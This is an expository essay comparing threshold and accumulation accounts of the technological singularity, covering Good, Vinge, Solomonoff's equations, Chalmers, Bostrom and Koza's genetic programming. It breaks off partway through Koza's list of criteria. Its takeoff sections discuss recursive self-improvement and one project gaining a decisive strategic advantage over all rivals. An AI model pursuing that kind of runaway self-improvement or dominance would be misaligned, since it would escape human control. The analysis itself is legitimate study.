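# The technological singularity: gradual accumulation of abilities or a single threshold

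## What the singularity means, and the two ways it might arrive

The technological singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and the human future becomes unpredictable. Mathematicians discussed versions of the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, science-fiction writers took it up in the 1980s, and by 2026 heads of AI companies were using the word to describe the present. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July of that year that the singularity had arrived.

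People use the word "singularity" to mean different things, and those who expect machines to surpass humans disagree about how it would happen. Some expect a critical point after which one system or self-improving process pulls far ahead of everything else. Others expect machines to overtake people at one task after another, so that nobody could say on which day machines surpassed humans.

### The history of the word

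John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who did early work on electronic computing, died in February 1957. In a memorial article, *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which appeared to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in the form we know.

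This sentence is Ulam's summary, though later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own. It comes just after a remark that people might one day lose interest in abstract science, and it does not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function settles toward no value, finite or infinite. That fits a loss of predictability better than it fits runaway growth, but Ulam did not explain which of the two von Neumann had in mind.

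In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" to such machines in a 1983 magazine article and a 1986 novel. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, became the version that spread. It defined the singularity as the creation, by technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence. Computers or large networks might "wake up", or people might become superhuman through close links with computers or through biology. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

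Vinge noted that his idea of the singularity had moved far from that of von Neumann, who seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress speeding up. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of new technology that it never properly absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity" and shifted its meaning back toward acceleration. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a future period, rather than a point, in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life.

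### Three meanings

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" had many meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) listed nine and found three main groups among them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already identified much the same three on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and argued that people should stop conflating them.

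One meaning of the singularity is accelerating change. Technology helps people build more technology, so progress speeds up, and anyone who expects the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will be badly wrong. In its strong form, the claim is that technology follows smooth exponential curves, so a careful forecaster can say roughly when a given capability will arrive. Accelerating change does not require an intelligent machine.

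The singularity can also mean a horizon beyond which the future is hard to predict. If human intelligence has produced all of history so far, people are poorly placed to foresee a future shaped by something smarter. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong form of this claim with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. The claim has a limit, though, because a weak player who cannot guess a single move can still predict who will win.

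The remaining meaning is Good's intelligence explosion. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process accelerates until it reaches some physical limit.

The three ideas of the singularity support one another in their mild versions, but their strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, is predicting events beyond the horizon, which are supposed to be unpredictable. They are also assuming that those machines would not change the pace of the trend. So a person who believes in "the singularity" without specifying which one may hold contradictory beliefs.

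### The threshold account and the accumulation account

On the threshold account, superhuman intelligence arrives when one system or process passes a critical point, after which its ability rises abruptly. The usual comparison is with a nuclear chain reaction. A pile of uranium just below critical mass does very little, but a slightly larger one can sustain a growing reaction. On this view, most of what happens before the critical point is a poor guide to what happens after it, and it matters a great deal which system gets there first. Good and Vinge both fit this account, since they expected machines to improve themselves in a runaway process.

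The accumulation account holds that superhuman intelligence is assembled from many separate abilities that reach human level at different times. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but that win did not bring any other skill to human level. In 2005, Kurzweil could already list computers that read electrocardiograms, landed aircraft and made credit decisions. John Koza, a computer scientist who bred programs by a process modelled on natural selection, kept a formal count of such cases. The economist Robin Hanson applies the same view to a whole economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky in which Hanson compared AI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, when many people improved many technologies and each became a starting point for others, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam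 engine to the railroad.

These two views differ on several separate questions, so it is a mistake to label them the fast view and the slow view.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

Progress is smooth when each step is about what the earlier trend predicted, however steep that trend is. A discontinuity is a jump well above the trend. Smooth progress can produce more change than a discontinuity. An ability that doubles every month grows by a little over 2 per cent a day, so no single day surprises anyone who has been watching, yet after a year it is 4,096 times what it was. An ability that stays flat for ten years and then doubles overnight has gone through a discontinuity, but it is only twice what it was.

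The size of a jump depends on the trend before it. If something had been doubling every ten years, an overnight doubling is a decade of progress in one night, but if it had been doubling every month, the same jump is only a month of progress.

Smooth growth can also look like a jump. Sandberg gives a simple model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from far below. People notice differences near their own level much more readily than differences among things they regard as stupid, so the machine seems stuck for years and then seems to shoot upward as it crosses the narrow human range. The impression that AI "came out of nowhere" is therefore weak evidence of a discontinuity. Establishing one requires measuring the ability over time and comparing it with a trend.

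Takeoff is the period in which machine ability goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and its speed is a separate question from its smoothness. If "far beyond" means a thousandfold, an ability that doubles every month gets there in ten months, and one that doubles every two years takes twenty years, but both grow smoothly. The terms "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff" blur this distinction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended a soft takeoff against Yudkowsky in 2021, but it was soft only in the sense that it had no jump. He expected the world to look "pretty crazy", with the economy already growing at a wild rate, even before AI reached full generality.

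Sandberg distinguishes local change, in which a single entity or small group pulls ahead, from global change, in which the whole economy moves. Smooth growth could produce either, because rapid growth can turn a short lead into a huge advantage without any discontinuity. If two developers' systems both double in capability every month and one developer is six months ahead, its system is 64 times as capable as the other's. If capability doubled every two years, the same lead would make the system only about 19 per cent more capable.

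The last question is whether progress feeds on itself, and here a little mathematics helps. A standard model that Sandberg reviews says that the stock of knowledge X grows at the rate

X′ = g · X^φ

where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Take X = 1 at the start and g = 0.1 per year.

- With φ = 0.5, the first doubling takes about 8 years, the next 12 and the one after that 17. Knowledge does feed on itself, and growth still slows in percentage terms.
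- With φ = 1, knowledge doubles every 7 years for ever, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- With φ = 2, the doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the formula reaches infinity at year ten.

Only the case above 1 has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Hardly anyone thinks infinite progress is possible, as Sandberg notes, and a formula that reaches infinity at year ten is best taken as a sign that factors outside the model will dominate before then. But the example shows why "AI will help to build better AI" does not by itself imply an explosion, because the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback.

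Feedback does not need a single leader either. In the economist Michael Kremer's model of human history, more people produce more inventions and more inventions feed more people. Population then grows in proportion to its own square, and the model runs to infinity in finite time with no machine in it and no one in the lead. (Actual world population left that kind of path in the 1970s.)

Four questions with two answers each allow sixteen combinations, all of them consistent, though some are more natural than others. The threshold account is the most committed, since it combines a jump, a fast takeoff, one system or process, and strong feedback. The accumulation account requires a belief in many abilities and little else. Most of its holders also expect smooth progress, but they can believe in a takeoff of ten months or a century, and they can accept or doubt feedback. Altman's 2026 announcement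 described a smooth singularity, a single exponential with no decisive tipping point.

### Where Kurzweil stands

Kurzweil holds the best-known of the mixed views that the usual labels miss. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote that the singularity will look like a break to people living through it, but that mathematically "there is no discontinuity, no rupture" and growth rates stay finite. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer has difficulty seeing, and explained that his metaphor was never a point of infinity.

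Kurzweil's forecast is among the fastest. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He expects the change to come through many technologies at once. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) names cheaper computing, a better understanding of human biology and engineering at ever smaller scales, which together let people join their own brains to AI. He expects people to merge with the machines, so he does not expect one machine to leave everybody behind.

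Kurzweil accepts that progress feeds on itself and that machines will redesign themselves. He differs most sharply from Good and Vinge in thinking that the old trend needs this self-improvement to continue, whereas they thought it would break the trend. In his view, unaided human minds would eventually be too slow to keep progress exponential, so machine intelligence takes over the work.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that computing power per dollar was doubling every year and that the doubling time was itself shrinking, so the line bent upward even on a logarithmic graph, where steady exponential growth looks straight. In the 2024 book, he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computation as in 2005. Doubling every year over those roughly eighteen years would have given more than 260,000 times as much. The book puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, and in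 an interview with Science Friday he described the record as an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph. His own figures therefore support smooth exponential growth in computing, which looks like φ = 1 in the model above, and count against the extra acceleration he used to claim.

Kurzweil still expects that by 2029 a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell it from a person by text, and that the singularity will come in 2045. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts reconstructed his argument for the 2045 date and found that it mostly extrapolates hardware and then adds a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. Someone could accept every point on Kurzweil's graph of computer prices and still put the singularity decades earlier or later, because the graph doesn't show how much computation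 that disruption would take.

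## The case for a single threshold

The threshold account began as an argument of a few lines about who designs machines, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). That argument made the paper famous, but most of the paper discusses how brain cells might represent meaning, because Good thought that people would need to understand the brain better before they could build a machine that outdid it.

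### Good's argument

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

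The second step makes this a threshold argument. Once a machine crosses the threshold, it is no longer only a tool but also a designer, so its quality affects the quality of everything that comes next.

Good compared his machine with "any man", meaning one person at a time. Thousands of people work together to design computers, so a machine that beats the best single engineer could still make slower progress than the industry. The fourth step also assumes, though Good did not say so, that the improvements from one generation to the next do not shrink so much that the series levels off.

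Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but this was wrong. His guess about how it would work has proved more accurate, since he expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He thought ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to guess on what principles.

### Vinge's reasons for expecting a break

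Vinge's case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* rests on speed. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals, while people test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence would test them faster still, and it could work on creating an even greater intelligence.

He expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers, who might be adjusting a few parameters on models that had until then seemed "catatonic". The human era could end a month or two later, or a day or two later.

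Vinge briefly gave another reason to expect a sudden change. He expected the software to be hard to devise, with many false starts, so by the time somebody got it right, hardware would be much more powerful than a brain. In *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a computing overhang and listed it with self-improvement as a reason control could pass quickly from people to machines. If computing power has doubled five times beyond what the program needs, its owners can run 32 copies on the first day.

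That would be a real jump, but mostly in quantity. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind, and he doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts at high speed would add up to one human insight. Spare hardware produces the weak kind, but the unrecognizable future he described depends on the strong kind. In the essay, he explains much less about how the weak kind leads to the strong kind.

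In 1998 Robin Hanson collected comments on the essay from thirteen writers, including himself. Hanson objected that people usually find the easiest improvements first, so getting smarter becomes harder along the way. Computer aids had been making engineers "smarter" for decades without speeding up progress in chips, because chips had become harder to design. Max More, a philosopher who shared most of Vinge's hopes, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because very fast minds would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people.

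Vinge answered each of them and conceded some points. He had never meant that anything would become infinite. He expected a near-vertical rise mostly by analogy with past progress, and he hoped to be wrong about the speed, since a slow transition would be much safer. He also found Hanson's more level-headed picture of superhuman minds increasingly plausible. These answers are fair, but they support an abrupt transition only with an analogy and an intuition.

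### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched the field of artificial intelligence, and he later worked out a mathematical theory of prediction by machines. He replaced the analogy with equations that Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, called arguably the first formal mathematical model of the singularity.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began with a list of milestones. The years in the last column are the sums of his intervals, counting "a few" as ten years.

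| Milestone | What it is | When, according to Solomonoff | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth meeting | Past | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985 | 1986–2035 |
| C and D | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself; a machine that reads almost any English text | 5 to 10 years after B | 1991–2045 |
| E | Problem solving near human level in several fields | A few years after C and D | 2001–2055 |
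| F | A capacity near that of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E | 2011–2065 |
| G | Many times that capacity | About 11 years after F | 2022–2076 |

Solomonoff avoided one weakness in Good's argument by comparing machines with a whole research community. He estimated that machines would take ten years to go from matching one person to matching that community. He thought the bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving. Machines can now read almost any English text, and they learned to do so, as he expected, but arguably nobody wrote down the general theory first.

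The interval between F and G comes from a model. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. Let R be the yearly spending on machines, scaled so that R = 1 would buy a second community in one year at the starting price. Then

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

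In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the money buys. In the second, computing improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubles computing power per dollar every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

Dividing one equation by the other gives c · dc = (R/A) · dx. Integrating from the starting point gives R · x = R + A(c² − 1)/2, and substituting this into the first equation leaves c on its own:

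dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term swamps the rest, and the community grows like the φ = 2 case of the knowledge model, which reaches infinity in finite time. Solomonoff put the wait at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Solving the integral exactly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38, which changes nothing important.)

With R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double for the first time, then 2.8 years, then 1.4. It reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before it becomes infinite. Without the feedback, if the machines did no research on computing and prices kept halving every four years, the community would be only about four times its original size after those eleven years.

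To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so the equivalent of ten thousand brains cost 100 billion. If the price halves every four years, it falls a thousandfold in forty, to 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the "infinity point" about eleven years later, around 2036.

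He settled for growth of at least a hundredfold rather than an infinity. An infinity in science, he wrote, usually means that the equations break down nearby. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

The model's infinity depends on the assumption that A is constant, so that a given number of researchers can speed up computing by the same amount however far computing has already come. If each halving of cost instead took twice as many years of research work as the one before, the same equations would give ordinary exponential growth, and with R = 0.1 the community would double about every five years forever. Algebra can't settle whether research gets harder that fast, because that depends on the returns to research effort.

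The model also has no threshold in the strict sense. Any positive level of spending leads to the infinity, and lower spending only delays it. The curve is smooth throughout, with no jump above its trend. Solomonoff derived an explosion without a critical mass, which is closer to Kremer's equation for world population than to Good's decisive first machine.

### Speed and intelligence

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, considered the feedback in Solomonoff's model the most compelling argument for a singularity. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gave Yudkowsky's short version of it. Computing speed doubles every two years of research. Once machines as capable as people do the research, they finish two years of work in two years, then in one year, then in six months, then in three months, and so on, for a total of four years.

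Hutter doubted that an explosion in computing speed would necessarily be an explosion of intelligence. If the computers in a simulated society keep getting faster, and the simulated people and their surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. Outsiders see a blur, and eventually something they can't tell from noise. Neither group has witnessed an explosion of intelligence. If the extra computing power goes into more inhabitants, no individual gets smarter either. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it isn't obvious that this continues at any size.

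This does not make a speed explosion harmless, since a society that does a century of research in a year would transform the world even if its members were no wiser than people. But it weakens Vinge's claim that the result must be incomprehensible. Hutter noted that if intelligence has an upper limit and people are not far below it, outsiders could record the fast society and follow what was happening by playing it back in slow motion. He thought it unlikely that people are that close to the limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote fourteen years later with other Google DeepMind researchers, no longer treats human-level machines as far-fetched speculation.

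### When Solomonoff's last forecast fell due

In a later lecture, *Machine Learning – Past and Future*, Solomonoff put the halving time for the cost of computing at 18 months. Using this figure in the 1985 equations cuts the wait at R = 0.1 from eleven years to about five and a half. He believed that people already understood machine learning well enough for machines to start shortening the halving time themselves, and said he would be "much surprised" if the singularity took as much as twenty years. He called it "a real discontinuity" and compared predicting what came after it to guessing what the universe was like before the Big Bang.

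The date of the lecture matters because its forecast ends twenty years later. *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, a page on his own website, lists the lecture under 2003, but he gave it in 2006. Dartmouth College (2006) includes it in the programme of a conference held on 13–15 July 2006, and *Ray Solomonoff*, a bibliography on a University of London site, places it at the same conference. The abstract also mentions "the next 50 years of A.I.", which matches the conference's title, *The Next Fifty Years*. The 2003 date is probably a mistake carried over from the neighbouring entry, for a lecture he did give that year.

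The twenty years therefore ended in July 2026, the month of Altman's announcement. But the singularity Altman announced was smooth, and nothing like the break Solomonoff described had happened by then. By his own standard, Solomonoff should have been much surprised. The date given in 1985, 2036, has not yet come.

Solomonoff also uses "discontinuity" loosely. His mathematics describes a smooth curve, and his comparison with the Big Bang is about the limits of prediction. The lecture's claim is similar to Vinge's idea of a horizon, and it does not show that any measured ability would jump above its trend.

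### Chalmers's premises

Good had assumed that the gains would not shrink, and Solomonoff had written the assumption into a constant. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made it an explicit premise. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, called human-level machine intelligence AI and anything beyond the most intelligent person AI+. AI++ is a machine as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

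1. There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether they are true. For the second, Chalmers argued that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend, such as a learning program that does better with more computing power. Having reached human level that way, they can push further. (Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can extend the method to get cleverer children at will.)

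The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no such method exists if, as most of his colleagues believe, some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) replied that McDermott had demanded too much. An intelligence explosion requires a program that vastly outperforms people, but that program need not solve every hard problem efficiently. People can't solve those problems quickly either, yet they are far more capable than other animals.

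The third premise depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that a rise in intelligence brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can always design another 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then after 25 rounds the latest machine is more than ten times as intelligent as the first designers. If each gain is only half the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers listed such diminishing returns among the possible defeaters, along with disasters and deliberate prevention. He and Hutter both thought the most likely defeater was disinclination, meaning that capable machines or people would choose not to continue.

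Chalmers also allowed for long timescales, taking "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Someone who expects machines to overtake people one task at a time over fifty years could therefore accept every premise. The argument supports superintelligence much more strongly than it supports a sudden arrival.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom supplied the missing account of speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

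rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom's threshold is the "crossover", the point after which most of the effort to improve a system comes from the system itself. From then on, optimization power (the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system) rises with the system's intelligence, and the outcome depends on recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve).

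- If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is a straight line.
- If recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence rises, growth goes as the square of intelligence and reaches infinity in finite time.

Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low near human level. A system might lack only one insight and, once that insight is found, leap from below human level to far above it. A machine that learns to read well could quickly absorb a library. A crossover that took only days or weeks could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

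The formula helps organize the disagreement but can't settle it. Nobody can measure recalcitrance separately, so in practice people infer it from the growth they are trying to predict. The formula also requires a scale for intelligence, and this is where Hutter's doubts weaken it most.

Hutter asked readers to imagine a world that consists only of chess. Perfect play exists there, so intelligence has a maximum, which he set at 1. If a program's intelligence at time t is t, it rises steadily and reaches 1 at time 1 without exploding. If we instead measure the same program by 1/(1 − t), it scores 2 at time 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, and its score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Bostrom's recalcitrance looks steady on the first scale and seems to collapse on the second, even though the program plays the same games.

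The same problem could affect real intelligence. Hutter and Shane Legg had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Their measure runs from 0 to 1, with an ideal agent called AIXI at the top. No computer can run AIXI, but machines could keep getting closer to it. Hutter saw that the effects could still be dramatic, since a tiny edge on the scale might decide who wins, as split seconds do in sport. But an explosion can't be inferred from the shape of a curve without saying what the curve measures. Computing power per dollar and years of research work have natural units, which is one reason Solomonoff's model is easier to test than Bostrom's.

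### The nuclear pile and the chimpanzee

Yudkowsky used two analogies to answer doubts about diminishing returns. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 exchange on the underlying question.

The first analogy is the pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team completed in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in such a pile produces an average of k neutrons in the next generation. With k = 0.9994, one neutron leads to about 1,700 in total and the chain dies out. With k = 1.0006, the chain grows without limit and doubles about every 1,150 generations. A change in k of roughly a tenth of a per cent therefore separates a pile that does almost nothing from one that would destroy itself if left alone. In Yudkowsky's analogy, k is the number of further improvements that one self-improvement sets off. He also argued that the years physicists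 needed to reach a k above 1 gave no indication of how fast the reaction would then go.

The pile shows how a smooth change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in an effect. It gives less support to the idea that the threshold would take people by surprise, because Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added each layer, and Fermi worked out in advance which layer would take the pile past 1. In a pile, k also hardly changes over the first few thousand generations, whereas self-improvement uses up its easiest gains as it goes. A self-improving process could therefore start above 1 and soon drop below it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats an explosion as only one form of recursive self-improvement, alongside simple acceleration and gains that soon stop.

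The second analogy is with the human brain, which is about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's and has much the same plan. Evolution had only a few million years to produce the difference, yet people have been to the Moon while chimpanzees live much as they always have. Yudkowsky concluded that near the human level, modest improvements in a brain can bring enormous gains in ability. If returns diminished sharply there, the gap between the species ought to be small.

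Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding, not for science or engineering, so their lack of technology shows how little technical ability had mattered until then. AI companies try to make every model useful, so he expected them to pick up the intermediate gains that evolution passed over. Yudkowsky could answer that evolution did not select humans for rocketry either, and that their general ability was a by-product of changes selected for other reasons. Christiano's reply still weakens the analogy, because it explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans without requiring ability to rise steeply with brain size.

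Hanson emphasized language, which lets people pass on what they discover. Human brains were roughly their modern size long before anybody farmed, and it took about ten thousand years of accumulated culture to get from the first villages to the Moon. On this view, there may have been a threshold, but the gains came from many people adding to shared knowledge. A machine might not need as long. Solomonoff noted in 1985 that training the first very intelligent machine would be expensive and the next one cheap, because its owners could copy the first machine's memory.

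### What its holders would expect to see first

Unlike most forecasters of the singularity, Vinge named its symptoms in advance. In 1993 he expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, a shrinking elite to do the truly productive work, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. He also predicted that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would then enjoy a golden age of powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". Kurzweil's record of computer prices shows that hardware progress did not level off.

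In his 1998 answers, Vinge added a test about software. If engineers kept designing large systems by fixed rules, he would bet on "Murphy's Counterpoint", a half-serious law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If the most powerful systems came to look more like animals, unpredictable and biological in style, he would bet on the singularity. Neural networks, which developers train rather than program rule by rule, fit the second description well. Vinge would also look for persistent technological unemployment and for leading research organizations that no longer ran short of scientists and engineers.

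These were good predictions, but most of them fit both accounts. Someone who expects machines to overtake people task by task would also expect automation to climb the job ladder and research groups to need fewer people. The record so far goes against Vinge's most specific description of the break itself, in which models are "catatonic" until a last adjustment wakes them. Language models wrote, programmed and did mathematics for paying customers for years without any such event.

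Solomonoff thought the approach to the singularity would begin when AI played a significant part in shortening the halving time of computing costs. If he was right, that time should shrink as machines do more of the research. A closer equivalent of Fermi's neutron counts, which tracked his reactor's approach to criticality, would be a record of how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, with human effort and spending held fixed. Anyone who expects a critical point should expect that number to climb towards 1 before the break and then pass it.

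## Koza's human-competitive results and the case for accumulation

John Koza spent years keeping a record of tasks on which a machine's work was comparable to a person's. Anyone who expects machines to overtake people one task at a time needs such a record. Koza had studied at the University of Michigan under John Holland, who pioneered the use of simulated natural selection to breed better solutions to problems. According to Popular Science, Koza wondered in 1987 why Holland's method couldn't breed whole computer programs, and this led him to develop genetic programming.

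### How genetic programming works

A person has to make some choices first. As Koza and Poli, in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, explain, the user picks the ingredients (the inputs a program may read and the operations it may perform), the size of the population and when to stop. The user also writes a fitness measure, a formula that scores how well a program does the job. Then the computer takes over:

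1. It generates a population of random programs from the ingredients.
2. It runs every program and scores it.
3. It picks programs at random, with better scores giving better odds.
4. It copies some of them unchanged, swaps randomly chosen pieces between others (crossover), and replaces a random piece in a few (mutation).
5. The new programs replace the old ones, and the computer returns to step 2 until a program is good enough or time runs out.

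Koza stored each program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs at the tips. Any branch can therefore replace any other and the resulting program will still run, though it may be useless.

The tutorial *Introduction to Genetic Programming* (Koza, 2004) uses a toy example to show how crossover, which swaps parts between programs, can produce an answer that neither parent had. The goal is a program that computes x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1, and the score is the total error, so lower is better. Four random programs compute x + 1 (error 0.67), x² + 1 (1.00), the constant 2 (1.70) and x (2.67). The computer stores the second program as x·x + 1, and crossover replaces its first x with the whole of the first program. The child is (x + 1)·x + 1, which equals x² + x + 1 exactly.

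That is a teaching example, with four programs and one generation. A more realistic run used 500 programs to search for one that computes x⁴ + x³ + x² + x. The best random program had a total error of 4.47 over 21 test points, and an exact solution appeared in generation 34. The solution needed the number 1, which was not among the ingredients, and computed it as cos(x − x).

### Subroutines that evolve

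Copying the same piece of code by chance into several places gets harder as problems grow, so Koza let programs evolve subroutines that they could reuse. He called these modules automatically defined functions.

His example uses ten rows of data, each giving the length, width and height of two boxes and the difference between their volumes. Without a subroutine, the multiplication of three numbers has to evolve twice, but with one, it can evolve once and be called for each box. Nobody tells the computer that calculating volume is useful. The subroutine and the main program evolve together, and fitness depends on what the whole program does. Later versions could also duplicate, create or delete subroutines during a run, so a person did not have to decide how many there should be.

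Koza found that subroutines reduced the computing needed to solve a problem, and that the reduction grew as he scaled the problem up. Each subroutine belongs to the program in which it arose, though crossover can spread it through the population. When the run ends, one winning program remains, and the next run normally starts from random code. Koza's tutorial lists libraries of reusable parts as a separate technique. So modules accumulated within a run, but it was mostly people who carried anything from one run to the next.

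### The low-pass filter

A low-pass filter is a circuit that lets slow electrical oscillations through and blocks fast ones. Koza's specification required one to pass all oscillations below 1,000 cycles a second and block all those above 2,000, with deviations of at most 30 millivolts in the first range and 1 millivolt in the second.

Each program in this run was a set of instructions for building a circuit. It started from a bare test circuit with two changeable wires, then inserted capacitors and inductors, added parts in series or in parallel, or connected a point to ground. SPICE, a standard simulator, calculated how the finished circuit would behave at 101 frequencies between 1 and 100,000 cycles a second. The fitness measure added up the errors across these frequencies, with no penalty for ideal values, a small one for acceptable deviations and a large one for unacceptable ones. A circuit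 succeeded if it had no unacceptable deviations.

The best circuit in the first generation had a single capacitor from the signal to ground, which drains away some of the fast oscillations. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, explains why runs tend to begin like this. Random construction almost never puts four working parts in the right places with matching values, but one capacitor in roughly the right place gives later generations something to build on.

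By the end of the run, the circuit was a seven-rung ladder, each rung with an inductor in the signal path and a capacitor to ground. George Campbell of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company had patented that design in 1917.

In a version with subroutines, the best circuit's ladder had one rung in generation 0, two by generation 9, three by generation 16 and four by generation 20. The same subroutine built both rungs in generation 9. The best circuit in generation 31 made five calls to a subroutine that had three connection points instead of two, and the circuit had the layout that Wilhelm Cauer patented in the 1930s. This is a small example of accumulation, since one useful part appeared and the rest of the progress came from repeating and modifying it.

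Popular Science dates the breakthrough to October 1995 and reports that Koza learned from a colleague that the circuit was a low-pass filter. But Koza had specified a low-pass filter as the objective, so the surprise was more likely that the computer had arrived at a patented one. He then had the machine work on other patented devices.

The same method later produced a telescope eyepiece. The computer generated 75,000 random lens prescriptions, which list the curvature, thickness and glass of each component. An optical simulator called KOJAC scored each one for a wide field of view with little distortion. After 295 generations, or about 22 million designs if the population stayed the same size, the best lens had a field of view of 65 degrees, compared with 55 degrees for an eyepiece that Noboru Koizumi and Naomi Watanabe had patented in 2000. It did not infringe their patent.

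Koza's group took six recently patented circuits and six patented lens systems as targets. In each set, only one of the evolved designs infringed the original patent. The others either used the inventor's principle in a different structure or solved the problem in another way. Koza's explanation was that there are many ways to meet a specification, and the search isn't biased toward the one a person thought of.

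### Eight tests and a ratio

Koza thought that AI researchers spent too much time on toy problems that mattered only to one another. His answer was a label, "human-competitive", for results that outsiders would have reason to respect. A result earns it by meeting any one of eight criteria:

- A. It matches or improves on a patented invention, or would itself qualify for a patent.
- B. It is at least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new science.
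- C. It is at least as good as a result in an archive that an internationally recognized panel of experts maintains.
- D. It is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of the fact that a machine produced it.
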